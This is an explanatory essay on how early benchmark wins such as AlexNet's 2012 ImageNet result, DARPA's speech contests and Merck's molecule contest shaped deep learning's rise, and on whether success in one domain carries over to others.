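# How much early benchmark wins drove deep learning's public momentum, and whether success in one domain carries over to others

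## Benchmarks, deep learning and the two questions

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It uses neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and "deep" refers only to the number of layers. Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, with long interruptions. Around 2012 these networks won several public contests by unusually large margins, most famously the ImageNet competition in recognising photographs, and within a few years deep learning was the dominant method in artificial intelligence. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of the field that draws on 45 interviews and a count of papers, Koch and Peterson (2024) observe that most histories attribute the whole change to that one competition. People who believe this often also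 believe that deep learning's success with photographs meant it would succeed in other domains. Judging either belief requires knowing what such a contest measures, which is narrower than its reputation suggests.

### How a classifier gets its score

The standard dataset for reading handwritten digits is MNIST, and *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) recounts its history. In its usual form, MNIST holds 70,000 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each labeled with the correct digit from 0 to 9. To a computer, each picture is a list of 784 brightness values, and a classifier is any procedure that takes in those values and outputs one of the ten labels.

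The simplest classifier keeps ten lists of 784 weights, one list per digit. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs the digit with the largest total. A neural network puts at least one more layer in between. Each unit in this hidden layer computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The ten final sums then use the units' outputs instead of the pixels. In symbols, with x for the list of pixels, the hidden layer is h = f(Wx + b) and the ten totals are Vh + c, where W, V, b and c hold the adjustable numbers and f is the nonlinear function. Without f, each total would still be a weighted sum of the pixels, so the extra layer would add nothing.

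A network of this kind with 300 hidden units has about 238,000 adjustable numbers, which a program sets through training. The numbers start at random values. The program runs some labelled pictures through the network, measures how far the ten totals are from the right answers, and uses calculus to work out which way to change each number to shrink the error. It then changes them all slightly and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The pictures it uses are called the training data.

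With that many adjustable numbers, a network can come close to memorising its training pictures, so a good score on them is poor evidence that it can read digits. MNIST therefore has 60,000 pictures for training and holds back another 10,000 for testing. The error rate is the share of those 10,000 that the classifier gets wrong. On a leaderboard from February 1999 that Barocas and colleagues reproduce, the simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0%, or 1,200 pictures. A network with 300 hidden units had an error rate of 4.7%. The best entry, which combined several networks of a type designed for images, had an error rate of 0.7%, or 70 pictures.

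A support vector machine, a rival method that is not a neural network, came just behind it at 0.8%, a difference of ten pictures in ten thousand. The margin of a contest win matters as much as the win itself, and this margin is weak evidence that the winner was better. For an error rate near 0.8% on a test of that size, the ordinary statistical uncertainty is about 0.09 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.1-point lead.

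A dataset with a fixed split and an agreed score becomes a benchmark once a community of researchers uses it to compare methods. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains that researchers may do anything they like with the training set, and that results on the test set determine the ranking. It adds that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, where anyone could try repeatedly for a better score, whereas statisticians would have kept them locked away.

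Held-out data protect against memorising but not against a change of circumstances, because the test pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures. This is true of MNIST. In the government data it was built from, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits, but the makers of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting them again. An error rate of 0.7% therefore describes new digits from the same mixed pool of American writers. Establishing its external validity, the degree to which it holds outside that setting, takes a separate test.

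The ImageNet contest needed a more forgiving score because it had 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds, and a photograph often shows several things but has only one label. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories per photograph. Top-5 error is the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among the five. If a program is shown a Welsh springer spaniel and ranks Blenheim spaniel first and Welsh springer second, its answer is wrong by the ordinary measure, top-1 error, but correct by top-5. Top-5 error depends heavily on the number of categories. Five different random guesses would give an error of 99.5% with 1,000 categories but 50% with the ten digits of MNIST, so top-5 figures from different benchmarks need to be compared with care.

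### Contests as a cure for distrust

The practice of sharing test data is older than most accounts suggest. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace it to the early 1960s, when Bell Labs researchers had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and offered copies to anyone who paid for copying and postage. In one of the first comparisons, a published method that had scored 78.4% on its inventors' own characters scored 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters. One of those inventors, Woody Bledsoe, then trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which Orr and Kang think is probably the first documented split into training and test data.

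A loss of trust turned this habit into an institution. From the 1960s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave a few elite AI laboratories millions of dollars with hardly any conditions. Results fell well short of the promises. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did, and his criticism helped to keep funding for the subject low for years. By the late 1980s the wider field was sliding into an AI winter, a period of declining funding and interest. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) go as far as to say that only a programme built on evaluation could have won funding in the US in the mid-1980s.

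DARPA responded by setting speech recognition laboratories a common task. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines the method as a combination of a numerical measure of success, shared training data, and an open competition. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Koch and Peterson credit a programme manager named Sears, who had a small budget and wanted to see a return on it, and say his successor, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987. Barocas and colleagues credit Wayne with the whole scheme. The proceedings of DARPA's March 1987 workshop, *Speech Recognition*, list Sears as the manager in charge.

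Two laboratories took part in the first round. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that relied on expert knowledge of speech. Its dictionary alone used more than 150 hand-written rules for how pronunciation changes in continuous speech. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen states. It estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound, then searches for the most probable string of words. The method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, the method nonetheless came out slightly ahead in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and won decisively the next year against a larger field.

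The test records make the first of those wins look shakier than the story does. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out sensible rules: laboratories received the training recordings first and the test recordings in the last week of February, and could not tune their systems on the test material. But the exceptions were broad, and some of the grammars that narrowed down the possible sentences had drawn on the test sentences themselves. More seriously, the two systems were tested on different speech. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) records that BBN reported on 100 sentences from four speakers, and Carnegie Mellon, about a month later, on another 100 from ten. BBN's system had trained on roughly half an hour of speech from each of its four speakers, while Carnegie Mellon's ten came from the part of the data meant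 for systems that must recognize unfamiliar voices. That task is much harder. BBN's own final report, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), gives two to three times as many word errors for unfamiliar voices, so a narrow lead under those conditions shows almost nothing about which system was better.

The organisers seem to have noticed the problem, because for June 1988 they chose a single set of 300 sentences for both kinds of system. By then there was better evidence for the statistical approach. BBN's word error rate, with a grammar that allowed only certain pairs of words, fell from 7.5% in October 1987 to 3.4% on the 1988 test. Some of that drop may have come from an easier test, since a fifth of the October sentences were ones BBN's system had trouble with in March. Schwartz and colleagues also found, to their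 surprise, that the system did best with a single pronunciation per word and that adding variants from phonological rules made it worse.

Benchmarks appealed to funders because they no longer had to take anyone's word for how well a system worked. In September 1987, Sears and Pallett were among three speakers who each read 30 sentences into BBN's system and watched the results appear, with between about 4% and 12% of the words wrong. Researchers complained at first, and one compared the regime to being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Competitions spread from speech to text retrieval and to vision, where companies eventually took over much of the sponsorship. By the time a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, its audience had spent 25 years learning to treat a large jump in a benchmark score as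 news. Koch and Peterson argue that this system of evaluation itself favoured deep learning.

### Taking the two questions apart

How much of deep learning's momentum came from a few early contest wins? "Momentum" here covers the number of researchers, money and public attention, which need not move together. The number of researchers can be gauged from papers, conference attendance and doctoral theses. Koch and Peterson, for example, counted mentions of five approaches to AI across 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Money can be tracked through grants, acquisitions, salaries and spending on computers, and public attention through press articles, web searches and mentions in parliaments. The history of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, shows the risk of using any one of these as a proxy for the rest. *Science* covered it admiringly, under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?",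 on the basis of toy demonstrations, but after a damaging critique in 1969, research on such networks nearly stopped for more than a decade.

Growth is easier to measure than a win's contribution to it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the win. The contest might have created growth that would not otherwise have occurred, brought it forward by a year or two, or merely given people a date to attach to it afterwards. The speech contests show the difficulty. Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system lost, and the university soon had a successful statistical recogniser called Sphinx. The benchmark may not have prompted this change, because the university demonstrated Sphinx in 1987, the year of the first tests, and had probably begun the work before the defeat. Dates alone cannot settle such cases. It helps to know what reasons people gave for changing course, and whether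 cheaper computing or larger datasets were pushing them the same way.

The second question is whether a win in one domain is evidence about another, a domain being a kind of problem with its own data and measure of success. Even within a domain, a result may not carry over. When BBN tested its recogniser on two of its own people in early 1987, using the word-pair grammar, it got 1.8% of the words wrong. With the same vocabulary and grammar, it got 10.1% wrong on four speakers whom Texas Instruments had recorded, perhaps because BBN's people spoke more carefully. A win also doesn't always carry over to the sponsor's own business. Netflix paid a million dollars in 2009 for a 10% improvement in predicting film ratings, but never put the winning entry, a blend of 104 algorithms, into service. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then streaming had given the company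 more useful things to predict than ratings.

Success in one domain can carry over to another in several senses, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them. The most concrete sense is the reuse of a trained model. A network trained on ImageNet's photographs already has weights that respond to useful visual patterns, so a developer with a different set of categories can start from those weights instead of random ones. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a common use of the ImageNet data in real applications. A developer can test the benefit directly by adapting the pretrained network to the new task, training an identical network from scratch on the same new data, and comparing the error rates.

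A researcher can reuse a network's design in a new domain without its weights, by keeping the arrangement of layers and training it from scratch. The fair baseline is the best method that specialists in that domain already use, properly tuned. Every design has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Networks for images typically apply the same small filter at every position, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. This has no obvious benefit for a table whose columns hold age, income and postcode.

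An even looser form of carryover involves only the general recipe of large networks, much data and much computing. The recipe can work in two domains that share no weights or design, just as an old statistical method worked in speech recognition once recordings and computing power became plentiful. Researchers can test this by enlarging the network and the dataset in the new domain and checking whether the error keeps falling. Claims about the recipe are harder to refute than claims about a particular model, because its defenders can always blame a failure on too little data. The recipe is also of little practical use in some fields, where the data do not exist and would take years to collect.

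A win in one domain can also give people confidence that a method will work in others, even if nothing technical carries over. Long before 2012, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, described a mistake of this kind as the fallacy of the first step, the belief that building a machine that performs some human-like task is progress toward general intelligence. Confidence is still a real effect, and one can measure it in forecasts and budgets. An investor who backs a protein company because a neural network won an image-recognition benchmark is acting on confidence, and the bet pays off only if some trained model, design or recipe also works on proteins.

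## What deep learning won in 2011 and 2012, and by how much

Deep learning's first big win came in speech recognition, a year before its famous win in recognizing photographs. By the end of 2012, neural networks had also set records at reading traffic signs, sorting pictures into 22,000 categories, and predicting how drug molecules behave. Fields measure performance differently, so these wins are usually compared by relative error reduction, which is the drop in the error rate divided by the old error rate. A program whose error rate falls from 20% to 15% has improved by 5 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. This measure makes small changes look large on nearly solved tasks, since going from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% reduction.

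### Telephone conversations

Engineers had tried neural networks in speech recognisers since the 1980s, but commercial products did not use them. In Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, Microsoft researcher Dong Yu explains why: "It all came down to performance." A refined version of the hidden Markov model that had won DARPA's contests in the 1980s performed better. It used Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves, to estimate how likely each hidden state was to produce the sound in each short slice of a recording.

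Microsoft's researchers replaced the bell curves with a deep network and kept the rest. The network takes in a slice of sound and the five slices on either side, and estimates the probability of each state given the sound. The Markov model instead uses the probability of the sound given the state, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the network's estimate divided by how common the state is. The telephone system had 9,304 states, each standing for part of a speech sound as it occurs between particular neighbouring sounds.

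The main test was on Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that the word error rate fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with a deep neural network, a relative reduction of 33%. Both systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech.

In November 2012, speech groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper that shows where the gain came from. A network with a single wide hidden layer, given one slice of sound at a time, got 29.4% of the words wrong, which was worse than the bell curves. Adding the neighbouring slices reduced the error to 25.7%. Arranging about the same number of weights, 45 million, in seven layers instead of one reduced it to 19.6%, and further refinements removed one more point.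 Most of the improvement came from depth, because although the deep network was also pretrained on unlabelled sound, this lowered the error by less than one percentage point.

The joint paper also reports smaller gains on other tasks. The networks made 23% fewer errors on Google's voice queries, 16% fewer on Microsoft's voice search (counting whole sentences), 9% fewer on YouTube videos and 7% fewer on broadcast news. The two smallest gains came against conventional systems that engineers had already adapted to individual speakers, so the margin depended a good deal on how much work had gone into the baseline.

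The headline result was also within reach of older methods. A conventional recogniser that trained on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to each speaker and made several passes over each recording had an error rate of 18.6% on the same telephone test, practically level with the network. The network's real advance was to reach that level with 309 hours of training speech and a single pass. Slides from Microsoft Research describe a more dramatic improvement, with error rates stuck for over ten years until the company cut them from about 23% to under 15%. The 23% seems to be the score of a conventional system with the smaller training set, since the one trained on 2,000 hours had already reached 17.1% on what looks like the test used in the slides.

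The method kept improving. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the relative reduction in errors on Switchboard at over 40% and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field. But none of these speech results was strictly a contest win, because Microsoft's researchers built the network and ran the baseline it beat. The benchmark was public, though, so others could check the result.

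### Traffic signs and YouTube frames

Neural networks also won image contests in 2011. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that a network by Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four that year. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, and the team trained it on graphics cards. Its best-known win was in recognising traffic signs, where it got 99.46% right and people averaged 98.84%. Its error rate was therefore 0.54%, less than half the human rate of 1.16%. This comparison with people does not show how far the network was ahead of other programs. Hsu says the four wins did not change the field of computer vision because the datasets were small.

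*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes how Google researchers tested whether a network could learn to recognise objects from unlabelled pictures. They trained it for three days on random frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network learned by compressing each frame and then trying to rebuild it. The researchers then used the features it had learned to sort ImageNet's pictures into 22,000 categories.

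The program reached 15.8% accuracy, which the paper reports as a 70% relative improvement over the previous best. That implies an earlier score of about 9.3%. The same improvement lowered the error rate from about 90.7% to 84.2%, a relative reduction of only 7%. An accuracy of 15.8% was impressive because random guessing among 22,000 categories would almost never succeed, but the program still got about five in six pictures wrong.

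### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The annual ImageNet contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled training photographs, a small part of the whole collection. Although the contest later became famous, only four teams competed in its main task, classification, in 2011, and six in 2012. Slides from ImageNet's organisers list 107 registrations and 30 submissions for 2012, but many of the submissions were variants from the same team.

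Five of the six used versions of the same approach. The University of Oxford's entry was typical. It described many small patches of each photograph with SIFT, a hand-designed summary of the edges in a patch, and with statistics about colour. It compared these patches with 1,024 bell curves that represented what patches usually look like, and recorded the differences in two lists of about 135,000 numbers each, one for edges and one for colour. These lists are known as Fisher vectors. A linear classifier for each category then used these numbers, and only the classifiers learned from the labels.

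The sixth team, from the University of Toronto, called itself SuperVision. Its members were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, and their network later became known as AlexNet. It has eight layers with adjustable weights and starts from the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels. The first five layers are convolutional. After some of them, a pooling step keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every output of the layer before. The final layer has 1,000 units, one per category, and a function called softmax converts their totals z into probabilities that add up to 1:

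p(category i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_1000)).

The network has 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. Training changed all eight layers together, so the filters that pick out edges and textures came from the data rather than a designer. Training took about a week on two graphics cards.

The official ImageNet results page lists two top-5 error rates for the SuperVision team, 16.4% with only the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. Most accounts quote the second. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, scored 26.2% with the supplied data. The fairer comparison is therefore 16.4% against 26.2%, a gap of 9.8 points and a relative reduction of 37%. Using the 15.3% figure instead gives a relative reduction of 41%. The names of the submitted files suggest that both SuperVision entries averaged the predictions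 of several networks, so a single AlexNet would probably have scored somewhat worse.

The losing teams' results in 2012 suggest that the older methods had stopped improving. Three experienced groups, ISI, Oxford and a joint French team from Xerox and INRIA, had refined the same basic approach and had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. ISI's most elaborate way of combining its classifiers beat its simplest by only about half a point. The previous year's winner had used the same approach and had an error rate of 25.8%. The comparison between years is approximate because the organisers changed some of the categories between 2011 and 2012, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

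The gap between SuperVision and ISI is too large to be explained by chance. The organisers repeatedly drew random samples from the test photographs and recalculated each team's error rate. This gave a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.0% to 16.8% for SuperVision and 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI, whose interval slightly overlaps that of third-placed Oxford. This method couldn't show whether SuperVision's lead would hold on photographs from other sources, which required separate tests that came later.

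An analysis by ImageNet found that SuperVision beat ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Its advantage was 52 percentage points on weasels and 39 on Great Danes, while ISI's largest advantages, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences, were 6 points each. SuperVision was weakest on plain manufactured objects such as ladles, which it recognised 31% of the time, compared with 11% for ISI.

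The contest's second task also required the program to draw a box around the object. SuperVision won that as well, with an error of 34.2% against Oxford's 50.0%, and did better on 825 of the 1,000 categories. But Oxford did better on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate, including small things such as ping-pong balls. ISI used Fisher vectors to win the third task, telling apart breeds of dog, which SuperVision did not enter.

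### Which ingredients were new

Most of AlexNet's design was old. Backpropagation, the calculus step in training, became widely known through two papers that Hinton co-wrote in 1986. Soon afterwards, Yann LeCun, then a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto, used it to train convolutional networks to read handwritten numbers.

Two parts of the training method were more recent. Older networks usually passed each unit's total through an S-shaped function. Near the ends of the S, where the curve is nearly flat, changing a weight hardly affects the output, so learning slows down. AlexNet's units replaced negative totals with zero and left positive ones unchanged, which made training faster. The other technique was dropout, which Hinton's group had only just developed. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular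 others. This guards against memorising the training data, a serious risk in a network of that size.

The largest changes were in the data and hardware available, rather than in the network itself. The ImageNet collection dated only from 2009, and Nvidia had made its graphics cards practical for general computing in 2007 with a programming system called CUDA. Training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which these cards do quickly because they carry out many multiplications at once. Krizhevsky had already written fast code for training convolutional networks on a much smaller set of images. According to Hsu, Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet, and he spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

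Hsu credits AlexNet with bringing deep networks, large datasets and graphics cards together for the first time. The Swiss team had already combined deep networks and graphics cards in 2011, so Toronto mainly added a larger dataset, along with dropout and a lot of tuning. AlexNet also needed far less hardware than Google's experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to AlexNet's two graphics cards, but it benefited from labels that took thousands of hours of human work to produce.

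### Merck's molecules

In 2012, the drug company Merck sponsored a contest to predict molecules' measured activity from their chemical structure, which helps chemists decide what to test next. It looked like the first proof that deep learning worked broadly, because the task was quite different from recognizing speech or photographs, which are recordings of things people perceive. The winning team's entry came from George Dahl, a Toronto student who had interned with Microsoft's speech group in 2010.

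*Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, by Ma, Sheridan and colleagues, describes the contest and what Merck learned from it. The contest used 15 datasets, each with roughly 2,000 to 50,000 molecules. Some recorded how strongly molecules block a target, such as an HIV enzyme, and others recorded how the body handles them, such as how much of a drug binds to proteins in the blood. Each molecule was represented by a list of several thousand numbers, mostly zeros, that count features such as two types of atom a certain number of bonds apart.

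Merck split each dataset by date. The training set contained the 75% of molecules that its laboratories had tested first, and the test set contained the 25% they had tested later. This is a harder test than a random split, and it imitates real use, in which chemists want predictions about untested molecules that may be unlike the earlier ones.

The score was R², the square of the correlation between predicted and measured activity. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they follow a straight line exactly. Merck's usual method, the random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. Its mean R² over the 15 datasets was 0.42, and Dahl's winning entry reached 0.49. Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov call this a relative improvement of about 15% in *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (2014). Measured as the share of variation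 left unexplained, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.51, a reduction of 12%. Ma and colleagues wrote that in ten years they had seldom seen any method beat random forests so consistently by such a margin.

The win was weaker evidence for deep learning alone than it looked, because the winning entry was an ensemble that also used gradient boosting (decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before) and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that predicts from similar examples). A combination of methods can beat a single standard method more easily than one method can. To protect its compounds, Merck had also disguised what the input numbers meant, so contestants could make little use of chemical knowledge. This favoured general-purpose learning methods over specialist ones.

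Ma and colleagues, including Dahl, addressed the first of these doubts by testing networks on their own. With one recommended group of settings, a network scored a mean R² of 0.496 and beat random forests on 13 of the 15 datasets. They had chosen those settings using scores on the same test data, which could have inflated the result, so they tried them on 15 more Merck datasets. The network beat the forests on 13 of those too, but by less, with a mean R² of 0.411 against 0.361. The gains varied widely across datasets. R² for binding to blood proteins rose from 0.42 to 0.60, while the network did worse than the forest on two of the original datasets.

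Their experiments also show which methods carried over from images and speech. Dropout and the newer type of unit both helped. Unsupervised pretraining, which had done much to revive neural networks, made the predictions slightly worse, although the team's software could not combine it with the newer units. On average, a network with one hidden layer of just 12 units did as well as random forests. Chemists' networks in the 1990s were about that size but could not handle thousands of inputs, so their users had to discard most of the information. The improvement therefore came partly from using all the inputs without overfitting and only partly from depth.

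Later comparisons supported the main finding. Dahl and colleagues used 19 public sets of laboratory results and again found that neural networks did better, especially when one network learned several related tasks together. But they split the molecules at random, which made the test easier than Merck's. Drug datasets contain families of near-identical molecules, and a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test data. *Large-scale comparison of machine learning methods for drug target prediction on ChEMBL* (Mayr, Klambauer and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by keeping similar molecules together, and chose each method's settings on data separate from the final test. Deep learning significantly outperformed every competing method, and in many cases its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory tests. The group that ran the comparison develops deep learning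 methods, which is a reason for some caution, but it published its data and code.

### The margins side by side

| Result | Compared with | Error before | Error after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech | Gaussian mixtures, same training data | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google voice queries | Google's existing system | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Broadcast news | IBM's speaker-adapted system | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
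| Traffic signs | Average person | 1.16% | 0.54% | 53% |
| 22,000 image categories | Previous best score | about 90.7% | 84.2% | 7% |
| ImageNet contest, supplied data | Runner-up | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |
| ImageNet contest, extra data | Runner-up | 26.2% | 15.3% | 41% |
| Merck contest | Random forests | 0.58 unexplained | 0.51 unexplained | 12% |

AlexNet's relative error reduction on ImageNet was not exceptional. Microsoft had reported a nearly as large reduction in speech recognition a year earlier, and the reduction on traffic signs was larger. Later ImageNet contests also brought larger relative improvements. The winning error fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 6.7% in 2014, a reduction of 43%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning errors of 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The 2015 score was the first to beat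 a trained human's error of roughly 5%. AlexNet's error, 16.4%, was about three times the human rate.

ImageNet stood out mainly because AlexNet faced stronger competition. In speech, the margin shrank when the conventional system had more data or more careful engineering. The Merck figure is the winner's margin over the company's standard method, not over the second-best contestant. On ImageNet, AlexNet was tested on the same photographs as rival entries that were built to win and used a method several strong laboratories had spent years refining. Those laboratories finished within a point of one another, and AlexNet beat the best of them by nearly ten points. It also replaced more of the existing method. Microsoft's network replaced one component of a speech recogniser, and Merck's contestants started from chemists' hand-designed features, whereas AlexNet used none of the hand-designed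 features on which all its competitors depended.

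## How the wins moved researchers and companies, and whether they would have moved anyway

In October 2012 Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to many of the field's leading researchers at a computer vision conference in Florence. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) quote a French researcher's account of the session in *Neurons spike back*, a social history of neural networks. He said that senior people objected that the method could not work for recognising objects, as they watched ten years of careful refinement go to waste. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun whether these networks differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same.

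The researcher, speaking in 2018, got some details wrong. For instance, he left out the runner-up and said AlexNet had 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. But Hsu also reports that veteran researchers were unconvinced and that LeCun called the result a turning point. LeCun was right about computer vision, where most ImageNet contestants were using deep networks a year later.

### How one score changed computer vision

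In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch guesses that for some tasks perhaps only five graduate students could read a paper and its code closely enough to assess it. A benchmark score makes the contribution clear to everyone else who trusts the benchmark. Koch adds that researchers sometimes pass over a more suitable dataset because a paper needs a widely recognised one to be taken seriously. He and his colleagues studied about 130 research communities and found that datasets from about a dozen institutions accounted for at least half of all use.

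ImageNet had this standing before AlexNet. According to the French researcher, people in computer vision had already been excited about it for three years. The four image contests that the Swiss network won in 2011 did not have this standing, which may be one reason those wins changed so little.

AlexNet's lead of nearly ten points made it hard to put the result down to luck or better tuning. The result was also easy to check, because the Toronto team put its graphics-card code for convolutional networks online, and anyone with two such cards could train a similar network. The Computer History Museum and Google released the exact 2012 program only in March 2025, but programmers had long since written their own versions from the paper.

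Researchers quickly imitated AlexNet. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody had entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest before it. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reports that "the vast majority" of entries used one in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The number of teams also grew, from 24 in 2013 to 36 in 2014.

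These figures count entries rather than researchers who changed their minds. Only six teams competed in the main task in 2012, so many of the later networks probably came from newcomers, and some of the older groups may have stopped entering. Hsu's broader comparison is better evidence that researchers changed their minds, because almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

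### The auction and the company laboratories

Companies moved even faster than researchers. Metz (2021) recounts in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that, within days of the AlexNet paper, the Chinese company Baidu offered Geoffrey Hinton and his two students $12 million for a few years' work. Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers first. He then set up DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plans to make any, because he and his students realised that technology firms would pay far more for a company than for three new employees.

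The auction took place in December 2012, during the annual machine learning conference NIPS at Lake Tahoe. Hinton ran it by email from his hotel room. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million, and the sale would close if an hour passed without one. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up that offered shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, nearly $15 million per person, while the price was still rising, and chose Google.

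Google bought DNNresearch in March 2013, according to the blog Marginally Interesting (2014), and other companies followed over the next year. In December 2013, at the NIPS conference, Facebook announced that LeCun would run its new research centre. Amazon set up a machine learning laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Computing power, as well as money, attracted researchers. Google's Peter Norvig told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

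The timing of Baidu's offer is good evidence that the ImageNet result prompted it. But all four bidders were interested in neural networks before October 2012. Google had started its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Microsoft had published its telephone speech results the same year. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, was courting the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, according to a *New York Times* history that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) carried. Kai Yu, who was behind Baidu's offer, already believed in neural networks and had met Hinton at a workshop meant to revive the subject.

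Yu already believed in deep learning but lacked the backing of his superiors. He urged them to recruit Hinton once the paper was out, and he thought the auction helped persuade them that deep learning mattered, because it showed how much American rivals would pay. The contest win and then the bidding got him a budget.

People also had results other than ImageNet in mind. The University of Washington's computer science department shared a *Wired* report about Google's purchase in which one of its professors, Ed Lazowska, explained why Hinton's work was important (UW CSE, 2013). He talked about language and translation, and about a live demonstration in which Microsoft's research chief spoke English and a computer repeated it in Chinese.

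The sums were small by later standards. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI, while the US government spent just over $6 billion on AI research. A single contest ten years earlier can at most help explain why the three companies were in a position to spend that much.

### Why benchmarks suited large networks

Koch and Peterson give less weight to the 2012 contest than to the system of contests around it. They interviewed, among others, the officials who introduced benchmarking at DARPA, the inventors of several learning methods, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. They also counted papers on five approaches to AI at 14 leading conferences, using words in titles, abstracts and topics to identify each approach. They then used a statistical program to estimate the underlying rate at which papers on each approach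 appeared and to find the years in which that rate changed.

The rate of publication on deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other methods stayed roughly flat. Because the field as a whole was growing exponentially, the other methods' share of papers shrank. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that takes up the argument, says the rival methods "rapidly faded away", which is true of their share but not of the number of papers.

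The 2013 break probably overstates how much the research changed. According to Metz, people who worked on neural networks in the 2000s often left the term out of their papers so as not to put off other scientists. After 2012 they had good reason to use it, and a keyword search would count that change in wording as growth. Several of the 2013 conferences also closed their submissions within months of the Florence meeting, so some of the papers behind the jump must have come from projects already under way. Neither point can explain the years of growth that followed.

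Koch and Peterson base their explanation on the fact that a benchmark rewards only accuracy. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers still valued other qualities too. They plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. The main theories of the time also favoured methods that were simple or needed little computing. Because data and computing power were limited, several methods scored about equally well, and the field moved between them partly by fashion. For example, support vector machines were popular in the mid-1990s and certain Bayesian methods in the 2000s.

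Larger datasets and graphics cards ended this balance between neural networks and rival methods. Neural networks became more accurate as they and their training data grew, while the rival methods could not use the new resources nearly as well. A laboratory could now improve accuracy by spending money on data and hardware. Once deep networks held the best scores, the safest way to publish was to improve the current winner slightly. Google and Facebook, which had the most data and computing power, gained the most and had little reason to look for alternatives. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

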